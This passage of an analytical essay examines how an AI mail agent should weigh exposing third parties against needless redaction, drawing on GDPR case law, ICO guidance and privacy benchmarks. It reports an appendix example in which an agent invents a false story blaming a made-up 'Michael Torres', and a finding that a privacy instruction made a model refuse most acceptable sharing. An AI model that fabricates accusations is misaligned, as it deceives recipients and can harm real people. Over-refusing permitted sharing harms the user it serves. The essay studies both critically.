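The strongest objection to false replacements is that they are lies. Xiao and colleagues reply that users are only managing what others learn about them, as people do when they tell a manager about "a personal appointment" instead of a therapy session. They limit the method to facts about the user and exclude medical, legal and safety matters where the recipient needs the truth. They also rewrote their source material so that the private facts concerned the user rather than a third party.

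That defence does not apply to Sam. Ana may decide what a contractor hears about her own health, but Sam has not authorised anyone to invent a story about Sam's. A false replacement can also harm someone new. In an example from the paper's appendix, which doesn't fit the limit just described, a partner asks the user about the disciplinary case of a colleague named James Peterson. The agent replies that the case really involved "Michael Torres", who left a draft memo in a printer tray. The reply got top marks for privacy, usefulness and naturalness, but if the firm employs a Michael Torres, the agent has falsely accused him of a breach.

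The same thing could happen in Ana's folder if the agent changed "Sam" to "Chris" and the office had a Chris. If Sam is software, the made-up name would mislead the contractor about a system they may have to work with. An agent that can't tell who a passage is about should therefore remove details or make them vaguer, and use labels that nobody could mistake for a name.

### The bill for 500 passages

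Over-inclusive treatment seems to do little harm in a single note, but the harm can add up across a mailbox. Suppose the agent finds 500 passages that might concern somebody, each with p = 0.02, so that about ten of them do. With Ana's illustrative losses, sending everything gives a loss of 10 × 100 = 1,000. Redacting everything gives a loss of 490 × 5 = 2,450, nearly two and a half times as much, because the agent removes 490 harmless passages to protect ten people. Redacting everything has a higher expected loss than sending everything whenever p is below the 0.048 threshold.

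Asking Ana about every passage would lose only 500 if she always answered correctly. But people in Yan's experiment took eight seconds per decision. At that rate, 500 questions would take her over an hour, and her answers would probably get worse long before the end.

Someone who judges a rule by its worst outcome may still accept the 2,450. A better reply is that the agent doesn't have to delete anything. In most of the 490 harmless passages, a vaguer line would give the contractor nearly everything the original did. Suppose that it loses 0.5 instead of 5 when nobody is affected. When somebody is affected, the loss depends on how much of the harm remains because the reader can still guess the secret:

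| What the agent does | 500 passages at p = 0.02 | Sam's note at p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sends as it is | 1,000 | 10 |
| Redacts | 2,450 | 4.5 |
| Makes vaguer, 10 per cent of the harm remains | 345 | 1.45 |
| Makes vaguer, 35 per cent remains | 595 | 3.95 |
| Makes vaguer, 80 per cent remains | 1,045 | 8.45 |

If the vaguer wording is good, using it is better than either sending the original or redacting it. For Sam's note, it is even better than asking Ana, which has an expected loss of 3 if she wrongly clears a fifth of the affected cases. If the wording is poor, using it is no better than sending the original. The value of the reply therefore depends on the quality of the rewriting, and the results of the two available studies conflict on that.

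The 80 per cent row roughly matches the test by Xiao and colleagues, in which generalised replies leaked about four fifths as much as unprotected ones. The 35 per cent row comes from *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (Cai, Huang and Hou, 2026). Its 149 email tasks required the agent to read private mail and notes before writing to somebody. A small model on the user's side rewrote each draft according to a list of what to keep, what to generalise and what not to add. A separate checker then approved the email or sent it back.

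Compared with the checker alone, this cut the share of emails that leaked something from 11.4 to 4.0 per cent (from 17 emails to 6). The share of usable emails rose from 85.2 to 92.6 per cent, but the whole gain came from emails rated partly satisfactory. The share rated fully satisfactory fell from 43.0 to 39.6 per cent. When the person requesting the email pressed for exact figures or raw records, 18.8 per cent still leaked. Models did the judging here too, and nobody compared the vaguer emails with emails that simply deleted the private parts.

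The two results are easier to reconcile than they seem. Cai and colleagues scored a single outgoing email, while Xiao and colleagues allowed two further questions, which hurt generalised answers most. The rewriting instructions also differed. Cai and colleagues' rewriter could remove details as well as blur them, and its instructions listed paraphrases and strong hints as leaks. In one case, it turned a school update describing a pupil's condition, recovery and test results into a general statement about health and care plans. In Xiao and colleagues' study, a phrase such as "a health matter" would not fool a partner who already knew about the medical appointments.

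For Ana's agent, this suggests removing the category along with the detail. "Leave after an operation" and "medical leave" both reveal a colleague's health information to the contractor, while "cover arrangements change on Monday" doesn't. Vaguer wording has another advantage over both deletion and sending, because Ana can add the detail when she lands if Sam turns out to be a database and the contractor needs to know.

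### Recital 26 and the Banco Popular comments

European law only partly supports the claim that an agent in doubt has to treat data as personal. A company's lawyers might hope to use that claim as a simpler justification for blanket protection.

Recital 26 of the GDPR, one of the introductory passages that guide how courts read the regulation, sets out the test for whether somebody is identifiable. The test covers "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person, whether by the controller or by somebody else. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) quotes those words from the matching recital in the rules for EU institutions. *Anonymous to whom?*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that what is reasonably likely depends on cost, time and the state of technology. The test is therefore broad, but a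 bare possibility of identification is not enough.

The leading case on how to apply it arose from the failure of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. In 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, had to decide whether the bank's former shareholders and creditors should receive compensation. It invited their comments and passed some of them, in pseudonymised form, to the audit firm Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would share their comments with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, and the SRB challenged that decision in court.

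The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release on the ruling of 4 September, sets out three findings:

- Somebody's opinion is information about that person. The EDPS did not have to examine the content, purpose or effect of the comments to establish this.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal "in all cases and for every person". If a recipient really cannot identify anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
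- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the controller knew when it collected them. The SRB owed that information whether or not Deloitte could identify anybody.

Ana's employer knows both Sams. Under the third finding, it would therefore still have to tell its staff who receives data about them, even if the pseudonym "Employee A" meant nothing to the contractor.

### "When in doubt, treat as personal"

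The second finding counts against a general presumption and means that whoever holds the data has to examine the circumstances. If data were personal for everybody whenever one holder could use it to identify someone, the Court would have had no reason to look at Deloitte's position.

The EDPB's draft guidelines offer two ways to assess whether data are anonymous, according to *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Under the contextual approach, an organisation examines what each holder could do. A cautious organisation may instead use the simplified approach, a shortcut that ignores differences between the holders' resources and gives a more conservative result. This optional approach is the closest the law comes to over-inclusive treatment.

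Like the court case, both approaches are mostly about whether a person is identifiable. If Sam is a colleague, the employer can easily identify Sam. But Ana's agent doesn't know whether Sam is a person at all, and rules on pseudonyms can't settle that.

Treating the note as personal data would help the agent decide which duties apply, but the agent would still have to judge whether sending it could cause harm. The GDPR allows personal data to be sent if there is a legal basis and a purpose and the person concerned is informed, and sending "Maria chaired the meeting" can easily meet those requirements. Opinions count as information about whoever holds them, so a colleague's complaint about the scheduling system is personal data about the colleague, even though the subject is software. An agent that redacted everything personal in this sense would remove nearly all of Ana's mail.

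### A change of definition that stalled

The European Commission proposed defining personal data from the holder's point of view. As National Law Review quotes the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. It would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. The EDPB and the EDPS objected that this went beyond the Banco Popular ruling and would narrow the scope of the law.

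The second half of the proposal matters most for Ana. An outside company that runs her agent may not know who Sam is, but the contractor who receives the folder could find out on Monday. Under the Commission's wording, the law might not have applied to the company's handling of the note, even though the company was passing it to someone who could identify Sam.

The governments in the Council did not accept the revised GDPR definition. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reported that a leaked draft had already dropped it, and the position the governments agreed in October keeps the old definition. Lewis Silkin reads their additional article on pseudonymised data, 25a, as following the Court.

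Critics read the text differently. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which draws on the campaign group noyb, reports that pseudonyms such as user IDs and even social security numbers would regularly fall outside the GDPR. It also describes a separate article under which companies that use AI would generally have a legitimate interest in processing personal data, including data about people who were never their customers, such as most of the people in Ana's mailbox.

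None of this was law by late November 2026, according to *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin.

### What the British regulator expects

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection under Britain's version of the GDPR, has published a report on agentic AI. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a part of that report, lists masking personal information and controlling what an agent may access among the measures the ICO expects as good governance. A designer can also make the agent ask a human before it opens personal information. The ICO notes that a personal assistant may need information about third parties the user deals with.

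The ICO's main demand is that organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful one day. This limit applies before the agent handles any doubtful case, and the ICO doesn't tell organisations to treat every such case as personal. An agent that cannot open the leave calendar can't leak it, whatever it infers about Sam. Limiting access in this way is over-inclusive, but it creates no false alarms in the text. Some of the companies and experts the ICO consulted warned that too little access would make agents much less useful.

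For health and other especially sensitive data, the regulator comes closer to a precautionary rule. It says organisations should assess whether their agent *could* infer such data, even if the task has nothing to do with health. If it could, they need a legal ground for the inference, or they can restrict the agent's ability to make it. They have to make this assessment once, before the agent reads any particular note.

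British law also requires personal information to be accurate. That is a further reason not to replace Sam's operation with an invented one.

### When one person needs the record and another wants it gone

So far, everyone who might be affected has wanted to keep the note from the contractor. Deleting records is harder because the people affected may want different things. Suppose Ana asks her agent to clear out old mail, and it finds this message: "Spoke to Sam about what Lee said on Friday. Sam may want to take it further." Lee would probably want the message deleted, but Sam, who this time is certainly a colleague, may need it as evidence.

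If the agent protects both Lee and Sam as affected people, it has to delete the message for Lee and keep it for Sam. Redacting Lee's name would spoil the evidence, and redacting Sam's would leave an accusation against Lee with no record of who could confirm it. Replacing Lee's name with a pseudonym would preserve the evidence as long as somebody kept the key linking it to Lee, but the record about Lee would still exist.

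Here the agent still has to estimate both probabilities and both losses, which the rule was meant to avoid. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that Sam will need the message, with a loss of 100 if it is gone, and a 50 per cent chance that keeping it harms Lee, with a loss of 8. Deleting the message has an expected loss of 5 and keeping it has an expected loss of 4, so keeping it is better. If the chance that Sam needs it were 3 per cent, deleting it would have an expected loss of 3 and would be better.

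Courts weigh the same kind of conflict. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin describes *Bisdom Gent*, in which a man who had left the Catholic Church asked the Diocese of Ghent to erase him from its baptismal register. The diocese crossed out his details but left them readable, and Belgium's regulator ordered it to erase them. On 1 October 2026, Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the EU Court, gave a non-binding opinion that the man may seek erasure. The national court must decide whether the Church has compelling reasons to keep the entry, such as administering the sacraments correctly.

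If the man wins, the Church would have to obscure the details that identify him, but it could keep the date and place of the baptism if they no longer point to him. That compromise works because the Church can still record that a baptism took place. It wouldn't work for Sam, whose evidence is useless without Lee's name.

The agent's best option is probably to move the message from Ana's everyday mail to a restricted folder and tell her that it did not delete the message. Lee gets some protection because fewer people can come across the message, and Sam can still use it. Neither gets everything that someone known to be affected could ask for. As with the record of an abstention, the agent's explanation shouldn't repeat what the restricted folder is meant to hide.

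### Telling people can tell on them

An agent that can't protect everyone might still be able to inform everyone. The ICO warns against "invisible processing", in which people don't know that an organisation is using their information and so can't exercise their rights. If the folder has already gone to the contractor, Sam has a strong interest in knowing.

But if the note is about one of the two colleagues named Sam, writing to both is certain to reveal that person's operation to the other. Telling or asking only one of them would also reveal it if that was the wrong Sam. If Sam is the scheduling system, both colleagues receive an alarming message about an operation nobody had, and each may wonder about the other. A single email to both would be worse, because each would see who else had received it. Notifying everyone who might be affected spreads the information to the people most likely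 to recognise whom it concerns.

Making the message vaguer has the same weakness as making the note vaguer. "A document that may mention you has gone to a contractor" reveals little, but a colleague who has just had an operation will worry, and others will ask what the document was.

A general notice in advance avoids most of this. Ana's employer can tell all its staff that work notes sometimes go to contractors, what kinds of information the notes may contain, and how to object. The notice singles nobody out, and it is consistent with the Banco Popular ruling, under which the duty to inform arises when an organisation collects the data. Sam could then ask Ana to keep the operation out of the notes.

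## How heavily a missed person should weigh against a false alarm

Every calculation about Sam's note so far has used a loss of 100 if the contractor learns about a colleague's operation and 5 if the agent needlessly removes a line about software. Two people who agree about p and about how carefully Ana reads could still disagree about what the agent should do if one of them thinks 100 is far too high.

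The table shows how much depends on that number. It gives the expected losses at p = 0.10, assuming that Ana wrongly clears 20 per cent of the cases in which somebody is affected:

| Loss if the agent misses a person | Send | Ask Ana | Redact | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.2 | 4.5 | Send |
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 4.5 | Ask |
| 1,000 | 100 | 21 | 4.5 | Redact |

Holding the folder loses 8 in every row. The best action changes from sending to asking when the loss from a miss reaches 12.5, and from asking to redacting when it reaches 175. Two people who put Sam's loss at 30 and 150 don't need to agree on the figure, because both should have the agent ask. The range depends on how often Ana wrongly clears affected cases. If she does so only 5 per cent of the time, asking is best from about 10.5 to 700, but if she does so half the time, it is best only from 20 to 70.

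Underestimating the loss does more damage here than overestimating it. If the true loss is 1,000 and the designer enters 10, the agent sends the note and loses 100 on average when it could have lost 4.5. If the true loss is 10 and the designer enters 1,000, the agent redacts and loses 4.5 when it could have lost 1. This is a reason to lean towards a high number when the evidence is thin, but only because a needless redaction does so little harm here, unlike in the note about a pupil's nut allergy.

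### What each mistake does, and to whom

Exposure is the most obvious harm from a miss. If the agent deletes a message instead of sending one, the missed person may lose evidence they need. Either way, the person has no chance to object beforehand and often never finds out. Not finding out makes the other harms worse, because if Sam knew about the email, Sam could at least ask the contractor to keep quiet.

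| Effect | Who bears it | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| Miss: an outsider learns a secret | Sam | Often nobody |
| Miss: a record disappears | The person who needed it | That person, perhaps years later |
| Miss: no chance to object | Sam | Often nobody |
| False alarm: delay or interruption | Ana and the contractor | Both, at once |
| False alarm: worse work | The contractor, then Ana | Usually both |
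| False alarm: Ana switches protection off | People in later notes | Often nobody |

The loss from a miss also varies from person to person, even for the same kind of data. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025), which classifies the privacy harms people experience, points out that apps for monitoring children can severely harm other groups, such as migrants and victims of partner violence. Suppose that revealing a colleague's new address causes a loss of 1 for most people but 2,000 for the one in a hundred who is hiding from a former partner. The average loss is then about 21, nearly all of it from the rare case. An agent that decides without asking would protect the address only when p is above 0.83 if it uses the typical loss, but would do so whenever p is above 0.19 if it uses the average.

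The last row of the table shows why even someone who cares only about people like Sam has a reason to take false alarms seriously. At p = 0.10, redacting a note instead of sending it lowers the expected loss by 5.5. Suppose each false alarm has a one in a thousand chance of making Ana switch off the protection, which would otherwise have covered her next 1,000 notes. Each false alarm then adds an expected loss of 5.5 to the original 5, which raises the threshold for redacting without asking from 0.048 to 0.095. The one in a thousand is a guess, but ignoring the effect amounts to guessing that the chance is zero.

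### Why complaints understate misses

Most false alarms affect Ana, who also chooses the agent, rates it, and pays for it or has her employer pay. Nearly all misses affect strangers, who may greatly outnumber the users. *Exploring interdependent privacy* (Franz and Benlian, 2022) reports that in the Cambridge Analytica case, about 270,000 people installed a personality quiz and the company obtained data on an estimated 87 million people, more than 300 for every installation.

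The bias in complaints can therefore be large. Suppose that Ana or the contractor reports every false alarm, but people discover and report only one in 20 misses. If the agent estimates losses from complaints, a miss appears to lose 5, the same as a false alarm. The threshold when the agent can't ask then rises from 0.048 to 0.50. At p = 0.10, sending Sam's note seems to lose 0.5, compared with 1.1 for asking and 4.5 for redacting, so the agent sends it.

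The developer could correct for this by multiplying the reported misses by 20, but would have to know that people report only one in 20. It is easier to plant invented notes about invented people in a test mailbox and count how many the agent exposes. This measures the miss rate without anyone reading real mail, but not how much harm each miss would do.

Usage figures are no better. *If You Can't Beat them, Join them* (2017), a paper on cloud apps, describes an earlier game-theoretic model in which an app's ranking did not accurately reflect the harm it could do to its users' friends. Even rational users who cared about their friends might adopt an invasive app in that model. Ana could care about Sam and still keep an agent that sometimes exposes people, because it saves her an hour a day and she never sees the exposures.

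### What people say and what they do

Research on how people value each other's privacy could perhaps supply the missing number. In *A Psychometric Scale to Measure Individuals’ Value of Other People’s Privacy (VOPP)*, Hasan, Weil and colleagues (2023) developed a questionnaire to measure this value through three studies with a US sample of 1,450 participants. Its 13 statements cover, for example, whether protecting other people's privacy is important even when it takes effort or spoils the fun.

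People with higher scores more often reported asking permission before photographing someone, with a correlation of 0.39, which is high for this kind of rank correlation. But the scores correlated only weakly, at 0.18, with concern about one's own privacy. A designer would therefore learn little from Ana's own privacy settings about how she would treat Sam's secrets.

Almost everyone claims to care about other people's privacy. Hasan and colleagues dropped the statement "I don't care about other people's privacy" because the average answer was below 2 on a seven-point agreement scale. They also dropped a statement about asking friends before passing on their phone numbers, because the answers varied too little.

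Behaviour is less reassuring. Franz and Benlian asked 330 Instagram users in the EU to imagine that the app wanted access to their address book. One group saw Instagram's ordinary prompt, and 18.7 per cent of them allowed access. The other group saw a warning that listed the phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays involved. To allow access, they also had to tick a box confirming that their contacts had consented. In this group, 7.9 per cent allowed it. (The paper reports a 62 per cent decrease, which refers to the odds. The share of people who allowed access fell by 58 per cent.)

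Of the 135 people who refused without the warning, only 8 mentioned respect for their contacts' privacy as a reason, compared with 33 of the 151 who refused with it. In both groups, many more worried about their own privacy or had no use for the feature. So most of the contacts were safe because the user's own interests happened to protect them. Ana's interests don't protect the people whose data may be in her folder, because she wants the contractor to have it.

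The 13 people who allowed access despite the warning chose to tick the consent box, though few people could honestly say they had consent from everyone in their address book. An agent that asks Ana to confirm that she has Sam's consent may get an equally unreliable answer.

The warning combined information, red text and an extra step, so the experiment cannot show which of them worked. The choices were also hypothetical. Reminders can backfire. Hasan and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people became more willing to post photos after a prompt to think about the privacy of the people in them.

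None of this gives the ratio of the loss from missing a person to the loss from a false alarm. A high score on the questionnaire shows that someone finds other people's privacy important, but not how many needless redactions they would accept to prevent one exposure. A study by Pu and Grossklags, which the 2017 paper also describes, estimated the monetary value people place on their friends' data by asking them to choose between options. Participants valued their own data significantly more. But the study measured how much a friend's data is worth to the user, and the calculation for Sam's note depends on the loss to Sam.

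*It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) comes closer. Its survey asks people to judge messages that an AI assistant would send automatically, from the position of the sender, the person the message is about, or the recipient. If people object to a message as its subject but accept it as its sender, a ratio set by senders will be too low. But most respondents probably knew agents from the user's side, since 120 of the 169 people in the survey's table of AI use had used them. Sam may be more like the 9 who had never used any AI tool.

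### Who should set the ratio

Ana knows best how annoying a delayed folder is, so she has a good claim to set the loss from a false alarm. Her claim to set the loss from a miss is much weaker, because that loss falls on someone else. It would be reasonable for Ana to choose the first number and for somebody who answers to Sam to choose the second. Her number also needs an upper limit. If she could enter 50 for a needless redaction, the threshold without asking would rise to 0.33 even if Sam's 100 stayed the same.

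Developers can set both numbers for everybody, and will do so by default if nobody else does. Evidence from other products suggests that they often overlook people who aren't customers. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) examined 49 apps. Nineteen had data-sharing settings for family members, but none of the 49 addressed the privacy of guests or passers-by in its policy or settings.

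Research on assistants shows a similar gap. Chen and colleagues' review found 118 risks that involve other people. Somebody had built or tested a response to 32 of them, 70 had only a proposed response, and 16 had none. The working controls for affected people mostly limit what cameras and microphones capture, which would not help somebody whose data is in a mailbox.

An employer is better placed than a developer to set this weight for this folder. It employs Ana, and Sam too if Sam is a person, and it has legal duties about the data of both. It can also ask its staff, in general terms, what they would mind a contractor knowing. However, the employer also wants the contractor's work done, and employees may hesitate to object. It also doesn't represent Ana's customers or the friends who appear in her private mail.

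A regulator is the only one of the four whose job includes protecting people with no connection to Ana. It can't set a weight for every note, but it could set minimum weights for broad categories, such as health data that an agent sends outside an organisation. An employer or user could then raise those weights but not lower them.

Current law is only a starting point. Kamleitner and Mitchell's *Your Data Is My Data* criticises regulation such as the GDPR for focusing on sharing between two parties when several are involved. Chen and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires an assessment of which groups certain high-risk uses are likely to affect, but an ordinary office mail agent may well fall outside those uses. Chen and colleagues recommend that guidance spell out whose information, instruction or resource is involved at each point. For Sam's note, such guidance would at least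 make clear that the instruction is Ana's and the information is Sam's.

### Choosing without probabilities

Some people would rather not use expected loss, because the agent's p may be little better than a guess. *Minimax regret* needs no probabilities. An action's regret is its loss minus the loss from the best action in the same circumstances. The agent finds the largest possible regret for each action, then picks the action whose largest regret is smallest.

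| What the agent does | Regret if a person is affected | Regret if nobody is affected | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Asks Ana | 21 | 1 | 21 |
| Holds | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Redacts | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The rule favours redacting. Asking has a maximum regret of 21 because of Ana's 20 per cent error rate. The regrets equal the losses here because an agent that knew the truth could always avoid any loss, so a rule that minimises the worst loss would also favour redacting.

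This is an attractive way to choose if the agent has never seen a mailbox like Ana's and would have to invent a value for p. The designer could also explain the answer to either side, because no other action would have saved more than 5, whether Sam turns out to be a colleague or a database.

The main fault of minimax regret is that it ignores likelihood even when the agent knows something about it. Suppose that only one in 1,000 such notes affects anybody. Redacting all 1,000 loses 4,995 and sending them all loses 100, but an agent following the rule would still redact. Its choice does depend on the size of the losses. If exposing Sam lost 10 instead of 100, the maximum regret would be 3 for asking, 5 for redacting and 10 for sending, so the agent would ask. A designer who adopts this rule therefore still has to defend the ratio between the loss from exposing someone and the losses from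 asking or redacting needlessly.

The choice can also depend on an option that the agent doesn't take. Suppose the note is on a scanned page that the agent can't edit. Ana can remove the page herself, and she wrongly clears only 10 per cent of affected cases. Asking loses 11 if somebody is affected and 1 if nobody is. Holding loses 8 either way.

- If the agent can only send, ask or hold, the least possible loss is 8 when somebody is affected. Asking has a maximum regret of 3 and holding has one of 8, so the agent asks.
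- Now suppose that the agent gets a tool for dropping the whole page, which loses 0 if somebody is affected and 30 if the page is about the system. The least possible loss when somebody is affected falls to 0. The maximum regret is now 11 for asking, 8 for holding and 30 for dropping the page, so the agent holds.

The new tool made the agent stop asking Ana, although the agent doesn't use the tool and nothing about asking or holding has changed. At p = 0.10, the expected loss from asking is 2 in both cases, the lowest of any option.

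If the agent can give a range for p, it can compromise between treating p as exactly 0.10 and treating it as completely unknown. Suppose it is confident only that p lies between 0.02 and 0.20. It can work out each action's expected loss at both ends of the range and compare it with that of the best action there. With Ana's usual 20 per cent error rate, asking is best at the lower end and only 1 worse than redacting at the upper end, while redacting is 3.5 worse than asking at the lower end. Asking therefore has the smaller maximum regret.

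Under the *precautionary principle*, people should guard against serious harm without waiting for proof. For Sam's note, this supports the same choice as minimax regret. The principle is less helpful when both mistakes are serious, as they are for the pupil with the nut allergy.

### A person who never agreed

Some people will reject the whole calculation because it weighs Sam's loss against other people's combined inconvenience. At a ratio of 20 to 1, the harm from 21 needless redactions outweighs the exposure of one person's operation, even though no contractor loses more than 5 and nobody experiences the total. Ana agreed to use the agent and benefits from it, but Sam agreed to nothing, so on this view no benefit to others can justify exposing Sam's secret.

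Defenders of expected loss can answer that most people use an agent on their own mailbox and also have their data handled by other people's agents. A rule that keeps total losses low would then benefit nearly everybody over time, including Sam. This answer is fair for people in similar positions, but it doesn't work for someone who never uses an agent, or for the colleague hiding from a former partner, who has much more to lose from other people's agents than she could gain from her own.

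A more general reply is that every rule short of doing nothing accepts some misses. Asking Ana exposes the people she wrongly clears, and even protecting more people than necessary exposes those whose passages the agent never notices. If the agent holds the folder back, Ana may still send it herself when she lands, without remembering the line about Sam. If Sam's right meant that nobody could take any risk with the secret, Ana could hardly send work notes.

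This reply shows that some risk is unavoidable, but not that Ana may impose whatever risk suits her. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without their agreement. The law allows this, but it sets speed limits and makes careless drivers pay for the harm they cause, rather than letting each driver weigh a pedestrian's life against a late arrival.

A mail agent could have a similar limit, such as allowing no action with more than a 1 per cent chance of exposing somebody. At p = 0.10, sending Sam's note carries a 10 per cent chance and asking Ana carries 2 per cent, so the agent has to redact, even though asking has the lower expected loss. With a limit of 5 per cent, it could ask. If Sam has already told Ana not to share news of the operation, the agent should treat the refusal as final, whatever the limit. The rights-based view therefore changes what the agent does, although somebody still has to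 choose the limit.

Deciding what the limit should apply to is harder. At p = 0.02, asking Ana carries only a 0.4 per cent chance of exposing somebody, but asking her about 500 such passages would expose about two people. If 50 of the passages might be about Sam and the errors are independent, Sam's chance of exposure is about 18 per cent. A limit on each email would not prevent this, so the limit would have to cover Sam's total risk. To enforce that, the agent would need to know which notes are about Sam and keep a running record of them, which would itself be a file on Sam.

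## How reliably agents detect affected people and state their confidence

A limit on Sam's total risk can only cover notes that the agent recognises as possibly about Sam. The four rules likewise protect only the people the agent notices.

For the notes it does notice, the agent also needs a usable value of p. So far, p = 0.10 has been an assumption.

### Seeing that several people are involved

IDP-Bench, a benchmark by Hussain and colleagues, tests whether models notice other people. It has 97 short scenarios about things like group photos, shared calendars and meeting notes, each with a vague instruction to share something. Eight open models answered nine questions about each scenario, each worded five ways, and two language models marked the answers.

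Six of the eight models scored above 90 per cent when asked whether the data belonged to several people. When they had to name the *secondary subjects*, the people involved besides the main one, Llama 3.1 70B scored about 80 per cent and the other seven scored below 74 per cent. Many of the wrong lists were partly right, including about a third of all the lists from the largest Qwen model. A partly right list can still be harmful, since an agent might redact one colleague's data and leave another's exposed.

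The scores above 90 per cent are weak evidence of skill, because the right answer was always "yes" to whether ownership was shared and always "no" to whether sharing would be appropriate. The benchmark therefore couldn't measure false alarms, and a program that gave those answers without reading anything would have scored 100 per cent on both questions. Models also didn't need to know who was involved to reject the sharing. They correctly rejected it 77 to 79 per cent of the time overall, and only about one percentage point more often when they had named the secondary subjects correctly.

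The models were also old, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families of 2024, and newer models seem to be much better at listing people. In *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026), models had to identify everyone in legal judgments and online posts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 96 per cent of the people, about as often as two human annotators agreed with each other.

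Those texts were clearly about people, but Ana's agent first has to decide whether "Sam" is a person. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) found that language models can fail at basic name recognition when a name is ambiguous.

### Missing context and the Camber method

Sometimes the text doesn't contain the information the agent needs. In *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025) tested how models judge whether sharing is appropriate when a scenario omits details. They paired each of 493 scenarios in which sharing would be wrong with an altered version in which it would be fine, so a model couldn't do well by always refusing.

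Each scenario had five short entries: the type of data, the person it was about, the sender, the recipient, and how the data would travel. In one, an insurance agent sends clients' "insurance information" to a coworker in a direct message. The dataset labels this inappropriate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro approved it on the assumption that the company's usual security rules applied. Someone who assumed the coworker did not work with those clients would have refused.

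Yi and colleagues built a framework called Camber to add the missing context in three ways:

- A neutral detail, for example that a former student had won recognition for work in environmental science.
- A detail that bears on the answer, for example that the student's record was marked "do not disclose".
- A detail that settles an assumption of the kind models had been making.

For the third, they asked the model to give a reason with each decision. Two researchers read a sample of the reasons and sorted the assumptions in them into nine kinds, such as consent, purpose, and whether the recipient was allowed to have the data. For each scenario, a model then wrote one detail to settle each kind of assumption.

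The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the most helpful detail of each type. Yi and colleagues count a scenario as positive when sharing is fine, the reverse of a test that looks for affected people. Precision is the share of approved scenarios in which sharing was fine, so low precision means leaks. Recall is the share of fine scenarios that the model approved, so low recall means false alarms. The last column can be calculated from the other two because sharing was fine in half of the scenarios.

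| What the model received | Precision | Recall | Wrongly approved, of scenarios where sharing was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenario | 86.5% | 69.0% | 10.8% |
| Original, plus an instruction to consider privacy norms | 91.3% | 40.6% | 3.9% |
| Neutral detail about the type of data | 93.9% | 72.2% | 4.7% |
| Relevant detail about how the data would travel | 99.8% | 88.8% | 0.2% |
| Detail that settled whether the person consented | 99.8% | 91.3% | 0.2% |

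The instruction cut leaks by almost two thirds, but the model then refused 59 per cent of acceptable sharing. Settling consent raised precision by 13.3 points and recall by 22.3.

Those gains are probably close to the maximum. The model that wrote the details had the correct answer and wrote each one to fit it. It had instructions to avoid giveaway words, but "the person has consented" nearly reveals the answer. Ana might not know whether Sam consented, or might be wrong about it.

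In the experiment, settling the assumption the model named for a particular scenario helped no more than settling a different assumption, so a single explanation of what the agent is unsure about is a weak guide to what it should ask Ana. Explanations from many decisions are more useful because they show which questions keep coming up.

Variation across repeated judgments may be a better sign of doubt than an agent's stated confidence. Yi and colleagues had Gemini judge each scenario 100 times. Its answers varied most where sharing was fine, and so did the researchers' labels. On the short scenarios, both varied less when clarifying details were added. An agent could judge several times whether Sam is a person and treat a split result as a reason to ask. A unanimous result proves less, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

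### Descriptions and clues without a name

Ordinary tools for detecting personal data look for names, numbers and addresses. *REDACT* (2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 records. The rule-based detector found only 7 per cent of the items in the most sensitive categories, while the language models did better on those categories than on less sensitive ones. An office that filters its outgoing mail with fixed patterns could miss the data whose exposure would do the most harm.

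Even a tool with good recall can miss some of the identifiers in a text. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) gives about 0.95 as the practical benchmark for finding direct identifiers, such as names, in clinical notes, and lists published results from 0.86 to 0.996. If a text contains 20 identifiers and the errors are independent, a tool with a recall of 0.95 finds all of them only 36 per cent of the time.

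Indirect descriptions are much more common than names. *DP-IPI* (2026) uses a set of 100 hospital discharge summaries with around 6,200 marked phrases that could help identify somebody indirectly, through their appearance, family, circumstances or hobbies. There are about 62 of these phrases per summary, so an agent that removed them all would leave little for a doctor to read.

The clues may also be harmless until someone combines them. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) tests this with 5,000 invented messages. In one example, a guest asks an accommodation provider for a juice box by the bed, a fridge that stays cold, and carbohydrate figures on the menu. Together these requests suggest diabetes, though each reveals little on its own.

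The benchmark's designers built each group of two to four clues before writing the message around it. They measured how far the clues moved a language model from a random guess towards certainty about the secret. Each clue alone had to move it less than 45 per cent of the way, and the whole group at least 50 per cent. They also added decoy details that revealed nothing, so a detector that flagged everything would score badly.

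Existing privacy detectors did poorly. Models small enough to run on the sender's own machine did far worse than large commercial ones, mainly because they missed most groups completely. Human reviewers rarely spotted the groups without help. But after training on similar messages, a small 4-billion-parameter model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model given only instructions. This suggests that models can learn the task, at least for messages built the same way.

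Ana's agent has a harder task than the benchmark's detector in one respect. The detector receives a profile of the sender's own secrets, such as having diabetes, and only has to find what reveals them. Ana's agent has no such profile of Sam.

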